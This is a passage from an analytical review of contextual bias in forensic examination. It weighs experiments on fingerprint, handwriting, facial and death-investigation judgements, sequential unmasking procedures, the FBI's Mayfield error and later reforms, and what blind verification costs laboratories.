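Thompson does not claim that his conviction rates match any real court's, and he notes how little anyone knows about the thresholds examiners use in casework.

### The case for letting context in

Curley, Munro and colleagues argue in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that task-irrelevant context can sometimes make examiners more accurate. Albright and colleagues cite Thompson's analysis against that view, but the last column of the table supports it. When 90 per cent of suspects are guilty, the loosest thresholds score highest.

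The argument is stronger if context lets examiners tell different groups of suspects apart. Suppose that half of all suspects belong to a group in which 90 per cent are guilty, and the other half to a group in which 10 per cent are. If the examiner uses thresholds of 3.00 and 1.25 for everyone, Thompson's figures give an average score of 54, with false convictions in about 0.8 per cent of all cases. If the examiner instead uses the loosest thresholds for the first group and the strictest for the second, the average score rises to 67, false convictions fall to about 0.7 per cent of all cases, and more of the guilty go to prison.

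Thompson accepts that reliable adjustments of this kind could improve the overall score, but doubts that examiners could make them. Examiners hear about a case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. He also points out that in the example, an innocent person in the first group faces an 8.1 per cent chance of conviction, up from 1.6 per cent. He cites the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who holds that courts should convict as many guilty people as they can without exposing any innocent person to undue risk. On that view, the higher score does not justify the adjustments.

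I find a different objection more telling, though it follows from the double-counting example rather than from Thompson's discussion.

The examiner's adjustment improves results here because nobody else can make it. Thompson's court follows a fixed rule and never learns which group a suspect belongs to. A real court usually hears about the confession or the criminal record and can give it weight directly, so if the examiner has already taken it into account, the court counts it twice.

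Many European examiners report a likelihood ratio, which removes the threshold but may not remove the bias. Thompson notes that an examiner who knows about an eyewitness may give a higher ratio, which is the error in the double-counting example.

The effect of bias also depends on who is biased. In the three-party model of *Whose Bias?* (2021), a biased decision-maker convicts on weaker evidence, which is always bad for the defendant. But an innocent defendant may prefer law enforcement with slightly biased beliefs, because those beliefs affect how it gathers information. This exception does not extend to several kinds of bias in what law enforcement wants, for which an innocent defendant always prefers less bias.

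### When staging pays

Staging is worth its cost when the following sum is positive:

net benefit = harm from errors prevented − harm from errors caused by late or missing information − handling cost

To estimate how many errors staging prevents, multiply the rate at which context would lead to a wrong finding by the fraction of those errors that staging stops. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that context would cause an error in 2 per cent of cases and staging stops half of them, while late or missing information causes new errors in 0.4 per cent. Staging then prevents a net 6 errors per 1,000 cases. If each error does as much harm as the loss of 200 hours of an examiner's time, staging is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 1.2 hours per case. If it stops only a quarter of the errors, the limit drops to 12 minutes.

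Probability theory gives the form of this sum but almost none of the values in it. Only experiments can show how often context misleads examiners and how much of that a change of order prevents. Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment showed that the first can be large without the second being large. Estimates of the errors caused by late information have to come from cases and trials, and estimates of the handling cost from laboratories. When Krane and colleagues wrote that sequential unmasking had "virtually no cost", they in effect set both close to zero. The relative harm of different errors is a value judgement. Thompson followed a legal tradition in weighting false convictions ten times as heavily as false acquittals, and he could have chosen a different ratio.

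## Experiments on examiners: the effect of context and of its order

Researchers have mostly studied the first quantity in that sum, the rate at which context misleads examiners. They have done much less research on how many of those errors a change of order prevents.

### Handwriting and fingerprints

In 1984, L. S. Miller of East Tennessee State University gave three forged cheques to 12 people trained in document examination. Six of them heard potentially biasing information about the case and received handwriting from a single suspect. The other six heard nothing about the case and received handwriting from three people. None of the people whose handwriting was supplied had forged the cheques. In the first group, four examiners attributed the signatures to the suspect, one reached no conclusion, and one eliminated the suspect. In the second group, all six eliminated all three people.

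If the groups had differed only by chance, all four errors would have occurred in the first group about 3 per cent of the time. But Miller both withheld case information from the second group and gave it something like an evidence line-up, so nobody can tell which change prevented the errors.

Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave each of five practising fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had previously declared a match in a real case. They led the experts to believe that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid bombing. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that one expert still declared a match, three said that the prints did not match, and one said that no definite decision was possible. The story was unusually strong, because an expert who believed it had good reason to think that the prints came from different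 people, regardless of what the ridges showed.

Dror and Charlton used more ordinary stories in a second experiment the same year. According to slides on the National Academies website, six experienced examiners each received eight sets of prints, for a total of 48 trials. The examiners had judged all the prints before in casework, without knowing that they would see them again. They had declared half of them matches and excluded the other half. In some trials, they now heard that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

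Later accounts give different figures for the result. Krane and colleagues count six changed decisions in 48 trials, or 12.5 per cent. Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka, in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, write that examiners changed 17 per cent of their judgements after hearing about a confession or an alibi. Both figures can be right if half of the trials included a confession or an alibi and half were controls. Examiners would then have changed four decisions in the 24 trials with that information (17 per cent) and two in the 24 control trials (8 per cent).

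On that reading, the experiment is weak evidence that the stories mattered. If six changes fell at random among the 48 trials, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least four landing in the half with a story. One expert also made half of the changes, according to a newspaper report reposted by the LCCSA, an association of London defence solicitors.

Examiners sometimes change their decisions even when they are given no contextual information. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiners had compared about seven months earlier. They repeated 89 per cent of their identifications and 90 per cent of their exclusions, so a control rate of 8 per cent is about what we would expect. But most of the changed decisions in the retest became inconclusive, whereas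 four of the six changes that Dror and Charlton observed went from a match to an exclusion.

### The dispute of 2009

When Jeffrey Wells asked for data on bias in DNA analysis, Krane and colleagues replied that empirical studies had "confirmed" that expectations influence fingerprint comparison, hair analysis and psychological assessment. Brent Ostrum then reviewed the studies and concluded that they had not confirmed this.

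Two studies found no effect. In 1989, Beckham and colleagues asked 180 mental health experts to assess defendants who pleaded insanity, and found no statistically significant bias between the groups. They suggested that practising evaluators may know the danger of bias and work hard to be objective. In 2007, Schiffer and Champod had 48 forensic science students analyse fingermarks. Neither background information nor the presence of the reference print changed how the students analysed any of the marks.

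Ostrum also objected that several of the other studies had used students, including both of Miller's (the second, in 1987, was on hair comparison). He thought the two 2006 experiments on real fingerprint experts showed some influence, but mostly in one direction. Context had moved several examiners from a match to an exclusion and hardly any the other way. He concluded, "Perhaps there is a problem and perhaps there isn't."

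Krane and colleagues had a good answer to the objection about Miller's students. Four of the 12 participants in the handwriting experiment were already court-qualified document examiners working for police agencies, and the other eight had finished their training. In the group given case information, one of the two court-qualified examiners wrongly identified the suspect, while one of the other eight got the right answer. Krane and colleagues did not respond to Ostrum's point about the two null results.

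On the direction of the changes, they replied that false exclusions matter too, because such errors can free the guilty. They added that most suggestive information in real cases points towards a match, since police tend to submit evidence they think is incriminating. They calculated a false-positive rate of "at least" 1 in 48, or roughly 2 per cent, from the single change towards a match.

That calculation is flawed. Only 24 of the 48 trials began from an exclusion, so the rate would be 1 in 24. One event in 24 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 per cent to 21 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the examiner's original exclusion was correct, but the prints came from casework, so nobody knew whether it was. Examiners also sometimes change their minds even when they are given no story about the case.

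The two sides also disagreed about experience. Ostrum thought that experiments on students could show little about fully qualified examiners. Krane and colleagues replied that if experience cured bias, every new examiner would at first give courts unreliable evidence. They compared expecting an examiner to outgrow bias to expecting a pilot to outgrow colour blindness. They also suggested, admittedly as speculation, that experience might make things worse by encouraging complacency.

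In the end, they relied on the burden of proof, arguing that because courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, anyone who denies that bias matters should have to show that it doesn't. This is a sensible policy for a laboratory while the evidence is thin, provided the remedy is cheap and works, but it does not make the evidence any stronger. Some examiners were less patient than Ostrum. Slides on the Arizona State University website quote a March 2009 letter to the US Senate in which the International Association for Identification, a professional body for examiners, dismissed concerns about contextual bias as based on "poorly structured research".

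### What later experiments added

Ten years later the literature was much larger. A 2019 systematic review by Cooper and Meterko counted 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, that showed an effect of confirmation bias. The count makes it hard to argue that forensic examiners are exempt from it. But it combines fields in which examiners measure things with fields in which they mostly interpret, and it does not give the error rate in ordinary cases.

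Some of the newer experiments addressed Ostrum's complaints directly. DNA analysts reached different conclusions about the same mixture depending on whether they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain. In another experiment, researchers searched a fingerprint database and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on the print at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it actually matched. The second experiment is stronger evidence than the 2006 experiments because the order of the prints was random.

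Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared forensic experts with novices. In that study, biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators' and undergraduates' impressions of a mock crime scene about equally. Stewart and Kukucka also cite studies in which context had more influence when fingerprints were difficult or bite marks were distorted than when fingerprints were easy or bite marks were clear. An average over all cases may therefore hide a large effect in a few.

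In 2025, two research groups extended this work to face identification, which police now often do with the help of software. Both groups tested members of the public. Their results show that the size of a measured effect depends heavily on what the experimenter counts.

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to act as facial examiners. For each of two crimes, participants compared the criminal's face with those of three candidates supposedly found by facial recognition software. All the candidates were presumably innocent. For one of the crimes, each candidate came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, which the experimenters had assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the face with the top score an average similarity of 4.2, the middle one 3.6 and the lowest one 3.2. But the scores made no difference to whom they picked as the criminal. Among the 110 people who picked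 someone, the three candidates each got about a third of the choices.

In the other task, participants saw biographical facts about the candidates instead of scores, and the pattern was nearly the reverse. They rated a candidate with a record of similar crimes as looking only slightly more like the criminal than the others, with an average of 3.5 against 3.1 and 3.2. Yet he received 51 per cent of the 84 identifications, about twice as many as either of the others. Another candidate had supposedly been in prison at the time of the crime, which should have ruled him out, but participants picked him 26 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the third, who had served in the Coast Guard. Many participants had probably not read carefully, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a short attention check.

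Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, also included cases in which the right person was present. They showed 195 people 36 short videos, in the style of security footage, of someone walking along a corridor. After each video, participants read either that a "super-recogniser", a person with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, had declared or ruled out a match with the next photograph, or that no super-recogniser had seen it. They then saw the photograph and decided for themselves.

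When the photograph showed the person in the video, participants were right about 82 per cent of the time without an opinion and 76 per cent of the time after reading a false opinion that it was not a match. When it showed someone else, they were right 79 per cent of the time without an opinion, 76 per cent after a false opinion that it was a match, and 83 per cent after a correct opinion that it was not. The drop from 79 to 76 per cent was small enough to be chance. False opinions therefore reduced accuracy moderately, and true ones sometimes improved it. People with better face recognition scores were no less susceptible to the opinions, although only one participant qualified as a super-recogniser. Contrary to expectation, Curley and colleagues did not find that opinions affected accuracy significantly more with blurred videos than with sharp ones.

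These experiments show that context can shift the findings of trained examiners as well as those of the public, but the size of the shift varies a great deal with the task. A laboratory cannot use any of them to determine how large the shift would be in its own cases.

### Autopsy first or story first

The largest experiment on the order of information with forensic professionals concerned gunshot deaths. For *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) emailed invitations to 1,111 members of an American association of medical examiners, and 252 took part. Of the 151 who gave a job title, 118 described themselves as medical examiners, forensic pathologists or both.

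Each participant judged four deaths, each from a single gunshot wound, and classified each as a suicide, a homicide, an accident, a natural death or undetermined. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. They also received a narrative and photographs of the scene, which the experimenters had prepared in two versions, one pointing to suicide and the other to homicide. In some scene photographs, the experimenters had digitally removed a gun from under the body.

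In one narrative, a security guard shot a co-worker, met police officers outside and died of a wound to the back of the head. In the suicide version, she hid behind a car after an exchange of fire, and the officers, who could no longer see her, heard a single shot. In the homicide version, she began to raise her gun and the officers fired at her.

One group of participants followed the order that sequential unmasking recommends. They saw the autopsy photographs and recorded a verdict they could not change later, then received the narrative and scene photographs and gave a second verdict. The other group saw the same material in reverse order and also gave a verdict at each stage. The table shows the published answers summed over the four deaths.

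| Shown first | Version of the story | First verdict agreed with the story | Final verdict agreed with the story | Final verdict "undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopsy | Suicide | 18 of 143 (13%) | 94 of 138 (68%) | 23 (17%) |
| Autopsy | Homicide | 76 of 126 (60%) | 99 of 124 (80%) | 11 (9%) |
| Story | Suicide | 69 of 135 (51%) | 59 of 132 (45%) | 43 (33%) |
| Story | Homicide | 95 of 145 (66%) | 82 of 140 (59%) | 45 (32%) |

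In the first two rows, participants gave their "first verdict" before they had heard any story, so they based it on the autopsy photographs alone. These verdicts were more often homicide than suicide. Among the participants who then read the suicide version, homicide verdicts fell from 66 to 5.

The story therefore outweighed the autopsy in either order, but more so when it came last. Across the two versions combined, 74 per cent of final verdicts agreed with the story when participants saw the autopsy first, and 52 per cent when they read the story first. Much of the gap comes from the undetermined verdicts in the last column, which were much more common among people who finished with the autopsy photographs, perhaps because the photographs had raised doubts about a story they had already accepted.

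Each person judged up to four deaths, so the 534 final verdicts are not independent. But even if one treats each person's verdicts as a single observation, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The figures show a considerable effect of order for single gunshot wounds, in the opposite direction to the one a supporter of sequential unmasking might have hoped for. Dror and colleagues nevertheless say that the order has "little-to-no impact" in these cases, because the story overrides the autopsy either way.

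### Why this does not refute linear sequential unmasking

The main reason is that a pathologist needs to know the circumstances of the death. The manner of death depends on who fired the gun, and a pathologist often can't tell that from the wound. If police officers report that they shot the security guard, "homicide" is the right answer, and a pathologist who ignored their report in favour of her first impression of the wound would be wrong. LSU only delays relevant information like this, and the participants here did use that information.

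Agreement with the story is therefore not a measure of bias. The deaths were real, but the experimenters had written and edited the stories to fit two opposite conclusions, so no verdict was correct for both. As the section on probability theory showed, a perfect reasoner reaches the same conclusion in either order. Since participants with the same version of the story had seen the same material by the end, the gap between 74 and 52 per cent suggests that at least one of the orders caused some of them to misjudge the evidence. Without a correct answer, we cannot tell which. Participants may have given the story too much weight when they read it last, or been too easily swayed by the photographs when they read it first.

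Another difficulty is that 474 of the 1,008 expected final verdicts (252 participants judging four deaths each) are missing. More than half are missing in the group that read the suicide story first, compared with 43 to 46 per cent in the other three groups. If the people who gave up differed from those who continued, that difference could explain part of the apparent effect of order.

Finally, the experiment tested only the order of LSU, with participants giving a first verdict before they received further information. They did not rate their confidence or justify changes, and there was no limit on how far they could revise their verdict.

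In that bare version, recording a verdict did little to reduce the influence of what came next, but it did preserve what the examiners had thought beforehand. In the suicide group, almost nobody suspected homicide in the final verdicts. Comparing these with the first verdicts shows that the autopsy photographs had suggested homicide to nearly half of those who answered, and that the story had changed their minds.

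Stewart and Kukucka make the same distinction for facial recognition software. They suggest hiding the software's scores until the examiner has recorded a decision, and say that this "would not necessarily prevent bias" but would make its influence more visible. This is a modest claim for delay, even though Kukucka helped to create LSU-E.

### Randomised tests of sequencing

Two preregistered experiments come closer to testing whether sequencing protects against bias. In the risk-assessment experiment described earlier, Oberlader and Verschuere found that irrelevant details about an offender swayed participants almost as much when presented late as when presented early.

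The data were about 21 times more probable if irrelevant details swayed people than if they did not, and about 7.5 times more probable if sequencing made no difference than if it helped. The second result is less secure because a quarter of the participants had applied the scale incorrectly. Without them, the factor falls from 7.5 to 2.75, which is weak evidence that sequencing made no difference.

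In their written reasons, 56 of the 99 participants who had the details from the start used case-specific arguments, such as the offender's lack of empathy, to justify rating him as more dangerous than the scale indicated. So did 53 of the 103 who had the details late. The 106 participants who never had the details could not use such arguments, but 47 of them still rated the risk higher than the scale on general grounds, such as a belief that sexual offenders usually reoffend. Reordering the case file would not remove that belief, because people hold it before they read the file.

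*Blind to the Truth?*, a preprint, reports a similar experiment in which 467 participants assessed a victim's statement. They first scored it on four criteria from a standard checklist for such statements and then judged its overall credibility. Some received contextual information before the scoring, some after it, and some not at all. The context strongly biased the overall judgement, and delaying it did not reduce the bias. The checklist scores, however, were the same whether or not participants had seen the context first.

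This second finding matters because sequencing most directly protects the first step, which here did not need protection. The bias entered when participants combined four scores into one overall judgement, by which time everyone in both context groups had the information. In their reply to critics, Oberlader and Verschuere call for tests of the other parts of LSU-E, with experts in place of lay participants, and for studies in which people think aloud as the evidence arrives. The preprint recommends a different measure, which is to standardise the whole procedure, including the final step.

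There is even less direct evidence for the tasks that sequential unmasking was designed for. The method is based on the assumption that seeing a reference sample distorts an examiner's reading of the trace. Schiffer and Champod tested a version of this assumption for fingerprints by varying whether students had the reference print, and found no effect. As of 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned trained fingerprint or DNA examiners to either sequential unmasking or seeing both samples at once, and then compared their errors on samples of known source.

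Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that context causes errors in 2 per cent of comparisons and that staging stops half of them, as in the invented example in the previous section. Researchers would need about 2,300 comparisons in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and more if some examiners make errors much more often than others. They could use fewer comparisons if they chose only difficult samples, on which errors are more common, but the result would then apply only to difficult samples.

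### How examiners revise fingerprint markings

A large study of American fingerprint examiners followed the recommended order but did not compare it with any other. Its 170 volunteers each examined 22 pairs of prints from a pool of 320 and marked the details they relied on (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016, *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints*).

In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, examiners first saw only the mark of unknown source. They recorded its clarity, marked its features, and judged whether it was good enough to support an identification, good enough only for an exclusion, or useless. If it was usable, the reference print then appeared beside it. Examiners could mark more features before deciding whether the prints matched, and they rated the difficulty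 of the comparison.

The two sets of markings show what each examiner saw before and after the reference print appeared. In a 2015 paper on these data, Ulery and colleagues reported that examiners who declared an identification had almost always added or removed features during the comparison. Revision was therefore normal, even among careful examiners.

The markings alone cannot show whether an examiner who added a ridge ending had noticed a real one or imagined it. To find out, researchers would need to use a reference print that resembles the mark but comes from a different finger, and count the features examiners "find" there that are not in the mark. The study also could not show whether recording the first analysis reduced errors, because all the examiners recorded one. Even a study of this size, with 3,740 planned comparisons in total, would fall short of the trial described above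 if researchers divided it into two arms.

The study does show that people can revise a first analysis after writing it down. This bears on a common worry about staged procedures, that people will defend whatever they have put on record.

### Whether a recorded finding sticks

Oberlader and Verschuere start from a general account of bias by the psychologists Oeberst and Imhoff, in which people form a belief as soon as they take in some information and interpret later information in light of that belief. If so, an examiner who has written "homicide" would read the rest of the file as support for homicide.

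Sequencing can protect the final judgement only if an examiner's first belief affects how she interprets later evidence. She forms that belief from good evidence, and it is supposed to reduce the effect of the suggestive material that follows. Without this tendency, the late information would influence her as much as it would have done earlier, and sequencing would protect only the record. But an examiner who holds firmly to her first belief will also hold on to it when it is mistaken.

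In the gunshot experiment, people who began with the story ended further from it than those who began with the autopsy. This is some evidence that clinging to a first verdict is the weaker tendency, because if it were the stronger one, they should have ended closer to the story.

Dror and colleagues also calculated how much verdicts changed between the two stages. The change was 45 per cent when the story came second and 16 per cent when it came first. In the group that saw the autopsy and then the suicide story, it was 62 per cent. They worked from the totals for each verdict and didn't track individuals, so two people who swapped verdicts would cancel out. The figures are therefore closer to a minimum for the share of people who changed their minds.

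The simplest explanation for the 16 per cent is that the story was stronger evidence than the photographs, and people in both groups followed it. Most people who had read the story stayed with it when they saw the photographs. Recording a first verdict cannot explain why they stayed, because the participants who changed so readily had recorded one in the same way.

An anonymous online survey, however, is a weak test of commitment to a first verdict, because respondents' reputations didn't depend on that verdict and no colleague or defence lawyer would ask why they had changed it. An examiner who signs a finding in a real case file may be more reluctant to change it, particularly under the LSU rules that discourage reversing a judgement marked as certain. The two randomised sequencing experiments don't test this, because neither recorded an overall judgement before the late information arrived.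 No one seems to have measured how much commitment those rules create, or how often that commitment preserves a correct finding rather than a wrong one.

How firmly an examiner should hold to a first finding also depends on what she learns later. A fingerprint examiner is right to keep to her finding after hearing about a confession. But if a pathologist learns that the security guard was alone behind a car when the officers heard the only shot, and still calls the death a homicide, she is ignoring the best evidence in the file.

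## What laboratories and surveys report about use and running costs

Krane and colleagues wrote in 2009 that sequential unmasking had "virtually no cost". They gave no figures, but pointed out that other sciences routinely work this way. The claim is plausible for DNA, because the analyst does much the same work in a different order. But the same group had warned in a 2008 letter that laboratories might eventually need organisational changes to keep irrelevant information from their analysts.

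Changing the order of existing steps may add almost no work, but somebody also has to record the initial finding, withhold the other material and, if the laboratory wants a blind check, repeat the comparison. The FBI laboratory took on much of this work after an embarrassing mistake, and two government reviews describe what happened.

### The Mayfield error

Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators, and the FBI searched for a match in a database covering more than 47 million people. The FBI identified the print as Brandon Mayfield's on 19 March, according to a later account by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General. In April the Spanish police reported that the prints did not match, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the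 Spanish police named an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print. Mayfield went free the next day, after two weeks in custody.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General could study the error unusually closely because its investigators knew the true source and the first FBI examiner had left a partial record of what he saw before he looked at Mayfield's print. To run the database search, he had marked seven features on the crime-scene print, four as ridge endings and three as forks.

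After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner reinterpreted five of the seven features to fit it better. Daoud's print later showed that his first reading had been right for four of those five. He also marked five new features that Daoud's finger does not have. The investigators and their consultants found little or no support for these in the crime-scene print, and concluded that he had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's.

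The examiner had marked those seven features in the order that sequential unmasking recommends. This did not prevent his mistake because, as he told the investigators, he routinely ignored his original markings once he began to compare. No rule required him to explain why his first reading had been wrong. His record was useful only to the people who later investigated the mistake.

A stricter procedure might not have cleared Mayfield either. His fingerprint and Daoud's were unusually alike, and the inspector general listed this resemblance among the major causes of the error. The examiner charted 15 features that the crime-scene print and Mayfield's print seemed to share. Ten of them also matched Daoud's print, and the other five were imaginary. With only the ten, the examiner would have needed a supervisor's written approval, which the laboratory then required for any identification based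 on fewer than 12 features. He might well have got it, since the unit chief had relied on the same ten.

### What the FBI laboratory changed

In 2006 the Department of Justice's inspector general recommended that FBI examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with anything. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that the FBI Laboratory now required examiners to finish and document their analysis before looking at any known print. An examiner who noticed a new feature during the comparison had to record it on a second photograph, leaving the first unchanged. Some other laboratories did not require examiners to complete the analysis first.

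The FBI's rules were closer to the 2008 procedure than to LSU. They did not limit revisions or require examiners to give less weight to features they found late, although the training materials advised caution. The 2011 review also does not mention a case manager who keeps the known prints away from the examiner. An instruction not to look costs little, but it depends on the examiner's self-discipline.

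The inspector general had expected one part of the reform, fully documenting database searches that led nowhere, to be burdensome, and suggested that examiners could first compare the candidates briefly and write up their analysis only if one looked promising. The laboratory made no such exception, which was probably wise because the suspect in the Mayfield case was a promising candidate from a database search.

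Blind verification was harder to introduce. Before the error, examiners could choose who checked their work. An internal review team proposed one blind verification per report, with decoy prints in the package. A unit chief who tried to prepare decoys with several examiners found the work difficult and time-consuming.

The laboratory settled for blind verification where it thought mistakes were most likely, mainly in cases where the first examiner had reached a conclusion about only one print. It included exclusions and inconclusive results so that the second examiner could not assume that a colleague had found a match. A supervisor picks an examiner from a different team and provides an unmarked photograph of the crime-scene print, without any images from the database search, because those would suggest a match. Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess the first conclusion.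 This is encouraging but weak evidence against leaks, since people can guess better than chance without realising it. A laboratory could easily test this by asking examiners to write down a guess and counting how often they were right.

All other identifications still went to a checker who knew the first examiner's conclusion and which finger to look at. The inspector general had found too little evidence to say that this kind of checking contributed to the Mayfield error, partly because a court-appointed outside expert had also identified Mayfield. But that expert must have known the FBI's conclusion, since he later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

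The clearest change in results was in how often examiners disagreed. The first investigation had found that examiners were expected to confirm each other's conclusions and hardly ever disagreed. By 2011, every examiner interviewed by the inspector general's staff had been involved in at least a few disagreements, though these were still infrequent. Checks had apparently become more genuine. It is impossible to say how much the new order of steps contributed, because the laboratory made many other changes at the same time, such as expanding new examiners' classroom training in the comparison method from about four hours to six weeks.

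### Blind checks in Houston and New Zealand

The Houston Forensic Science Center uses blind verification for firearms evidence. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, the two examiners initially reached different conclusions in 8 of the 40 verifications completed so far. In each case they discussed their reasons until they agreed, without needing a third examiner.

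A disagreement rate of one in five is high, though with only 40 cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 36 per cent. If the second examiners had known the first answer, some would probably have agreed with it, and the laboratory would never have learned that those cases were in doubt. The figures do not show which examiner was right. All eight pairs eventually agreed, but this is not reassuring, because colleagues who discuss a case are no longer blind and the more confident one may prevail.

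The inspector general had the same worry about the FBI, where one examiner might be "talked into" agreeing with another, and recommended that new examiners look at disputed cases from the start. The FBI kept the discussions but requires another examiner to verify blind any identification that emerges from a dispute before the laboratory reports it. This sensible precaution takes up yet more of an examiner's time.

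New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research adopted a similar check for bloodstain patterns. *Contextual Information Management* (2018) describes the protocol, in which the checker works without the case information or the first examiner's notes. The institute consulted managers and forensic staff at length before designing it, and wanted it to disrupt the existing workflow as little as possible. Withholding case information from the checker is often easier than withholding it from the first examiner, who may need to know, for instance, that paramedics moved the body before anyone photographed the stains.

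It is unclear how many laboratories do something of this kind. Albright and colleagues say that some restrict their examiners to task-relevant information. Olckers and Hammatt (2021), in *Science serving justice*, call sequential unmasking one of the commonly used tools against bias in DNA work, but they don't say how many laboratories use it. They also mention that Camilleri and colleagues developed and put into use a risk-based tool for managing bias, which can involve removing irrelevant case information.

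### Measured and expected costs

Most published statements about cost are expectations or general impressions:

| Measure | Stated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential unmasking of DNA profiles | "Virtually no cost" | Assertion by Krane and colleagues |
| The FBI reforms | Significant changes to procedures, organisation and workload management | The inspector general's expectation in 2006 |
| Decoys for FBI blind verification | Difficult and time-consuming to prepare | A unit chief's experience |
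| Invented test cases in Houston | Significant initial spending on supplies, then low annual preparation costs except in toxicology | The laboratory's estimates |
| Blind checks of bloodstains in New Zealand | Minimal effect on workflow | An aim of the design |

The Houston estimates come closest to a measurement, but they cover supplies for test cases that the laboratory invents to check its own work, not the time that masking adds to a real case. In the worked example in the section on probability theory, staging was worthwhile if it added less than 1.2 hours per case, or less than 12 minutes on a more pessimistic assumption. None of the laboratories' or surveys' statements can be converted into minutes per case, so they don't show whether a real laboratory would stay within either limit.

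The FBI's choices may be better evidence of running costs than anyone's estimate. The FBI required every examiner to follow the new order and document the analysis, but reserved blind verification for selected cases because it did not want to slow casework. This is consistent with reordering adding little work and duplication adding much more. Krane and colleagues may therefore have been roughly right about how much work changing the order itself adds. But their procedure also needs a case manager, which the FBI avoids by trusting examiners not to look ahead.

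Written initial findings can also cause trouble in court. FBI examiners had to record every disagreement and how they resolved it, and the laboratory sends these notes to prosecutors, who may have to disclose them to the defence. An examiner might find a print usable, compare it with one suspect's, and then decide it is too unclear to identify anyone. If the laboratory later identifies someone else from the same print, the defence can point to the earlier note. The inspector general thought the FBI would obviously have difficulty defending such an identification. The defence ought to have this information, but examiners who expect cross-examination have a reason to write vague initial findings or avoid changing them.

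### What examiners know and what they want to know

Laboratories may have a lot of irrelevant information to mask. As the first section mentioned, fingerprint experts learn of a suspect's criminal history more than 40 per cent of the time. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, a paper on automated fingerprint searches, describes one way examiners learn irrelevant information. In some police organisations, the same person collects prints at the crime scene and later searches the database for them. Investigators often tell that person which surfaces interest them, and may reveal their theory of the crime in doing so.

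For the search, the examiner needs to know what the object was, its surface type, where the print was on it and how someone made the print visible. A case manager who withholds the other case information achieves little if the examiner already heard it at the scene. The laboratory would then have to give the search to somebody else, which is harder for a small police unit than for the FBI.

Practitioners have resisted masking for several reasons. Rudin, Krane and colleagues (2010), in *Beer, Wine, and Forensic Science*, reported that the forensic community widely accepted bias as part of human nature but still opposed measures against it. Some practitioners believed that education and experience could make a scientist immune to bias. Others relied on existing quality checks or feared losing information they needed.

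This account of the opposition comes from people who were campaigning for the reform, and it doesn't give the number of examiners who held each view. The first belief does fit what psychologists call the bias blind spot, which Dror describes as people's relative blindness to their own biases. An examiner can sincerely accept that experts in general are open to bias and still see no need for a procedure that restricts her own work. Dror adds that people often mistake bias for a lack of integrity or competence. Examiners who make that mistake may feel accused by a masking rule.

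Whether the fear of losing information is reasonable depends on the question the examiner has to answer. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Context information when evaluating examination findings at the activity level* (2022) covers cases where the question is how a trace got somewhere, not only whose it is. The expert considers how the people involved were related to each other and to the place, the history of the objects, and what the victim, the suspect and the emergency services did. If a man's DNA is on the knife that killed his flatmate, an expert asked how it got there needs to know whether he also used the knife to cook, but an analyst asked only whose DNA it is needs none of this context.

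A laboratory cannot draw up a single list of facts to withhold from examiners, so someone has to decide what is relevant to each question. An examiner who answers two questions about the same knife may need to finish the first before she learns what she needs for the second.

Experienced practitioners can also disagree about the best order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* reports a survey of 52 legal psychologists about a fictional case file, which included the transcript and recording of a child's police interview and a written statement from the suspect. The most popular order, chosen by 19 respondents (36.5 per cent), was transcript, recording, suspect's statement. Another 16 (just under 31 per cent) preferred to watch the recording before reading the transcript, and also left the suspect's statement until last.

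Across all the orders given, 24 respondents would start with the transcript, 18 with the recording and 3 with the suspect's statement. Four said it depended on the type of case, and three used no particular order. The respondents had worked on an average of about 119 such cases each, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the lack of consensus. But Otgaar and colleagues found many of them through their own contacts and professional associations, so the percentages may not hold for legal psychologists in general.

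Respondents who would read the suspect's statement first thought it would help them think of other explanations for the allegation. Supporters of LSU-E would see the statement as a source of bias and leave it until last. But a psychologist who is inclined to believe the child before opening the file might judge the interview more fairly with a rival account in mind. The survey recorded preferences and did not test which order led to better judgements.

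The psychologists also considered a wide range of information relevant. Asked what they looked for in a case file, 24 named the quality of the interview, 23 information about the child and 21 the circumstances in which the child first disclosed the abuse. Eleven mentioned other witnesses, 11 other forensic evidence and 10 the suspect's statements, all three of which a case manager would keep from a fingerprint examiner.

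### Official positions

American official bodies have endorsed the general principle more clearly than any particular procedure. In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the standard method of fingerprint comparison did not guard against bias. The National Commission on Forensic Science later issued the advice on task-relevant information quoted above. Both bodies were advisory, so laboratories were free to ignore them.

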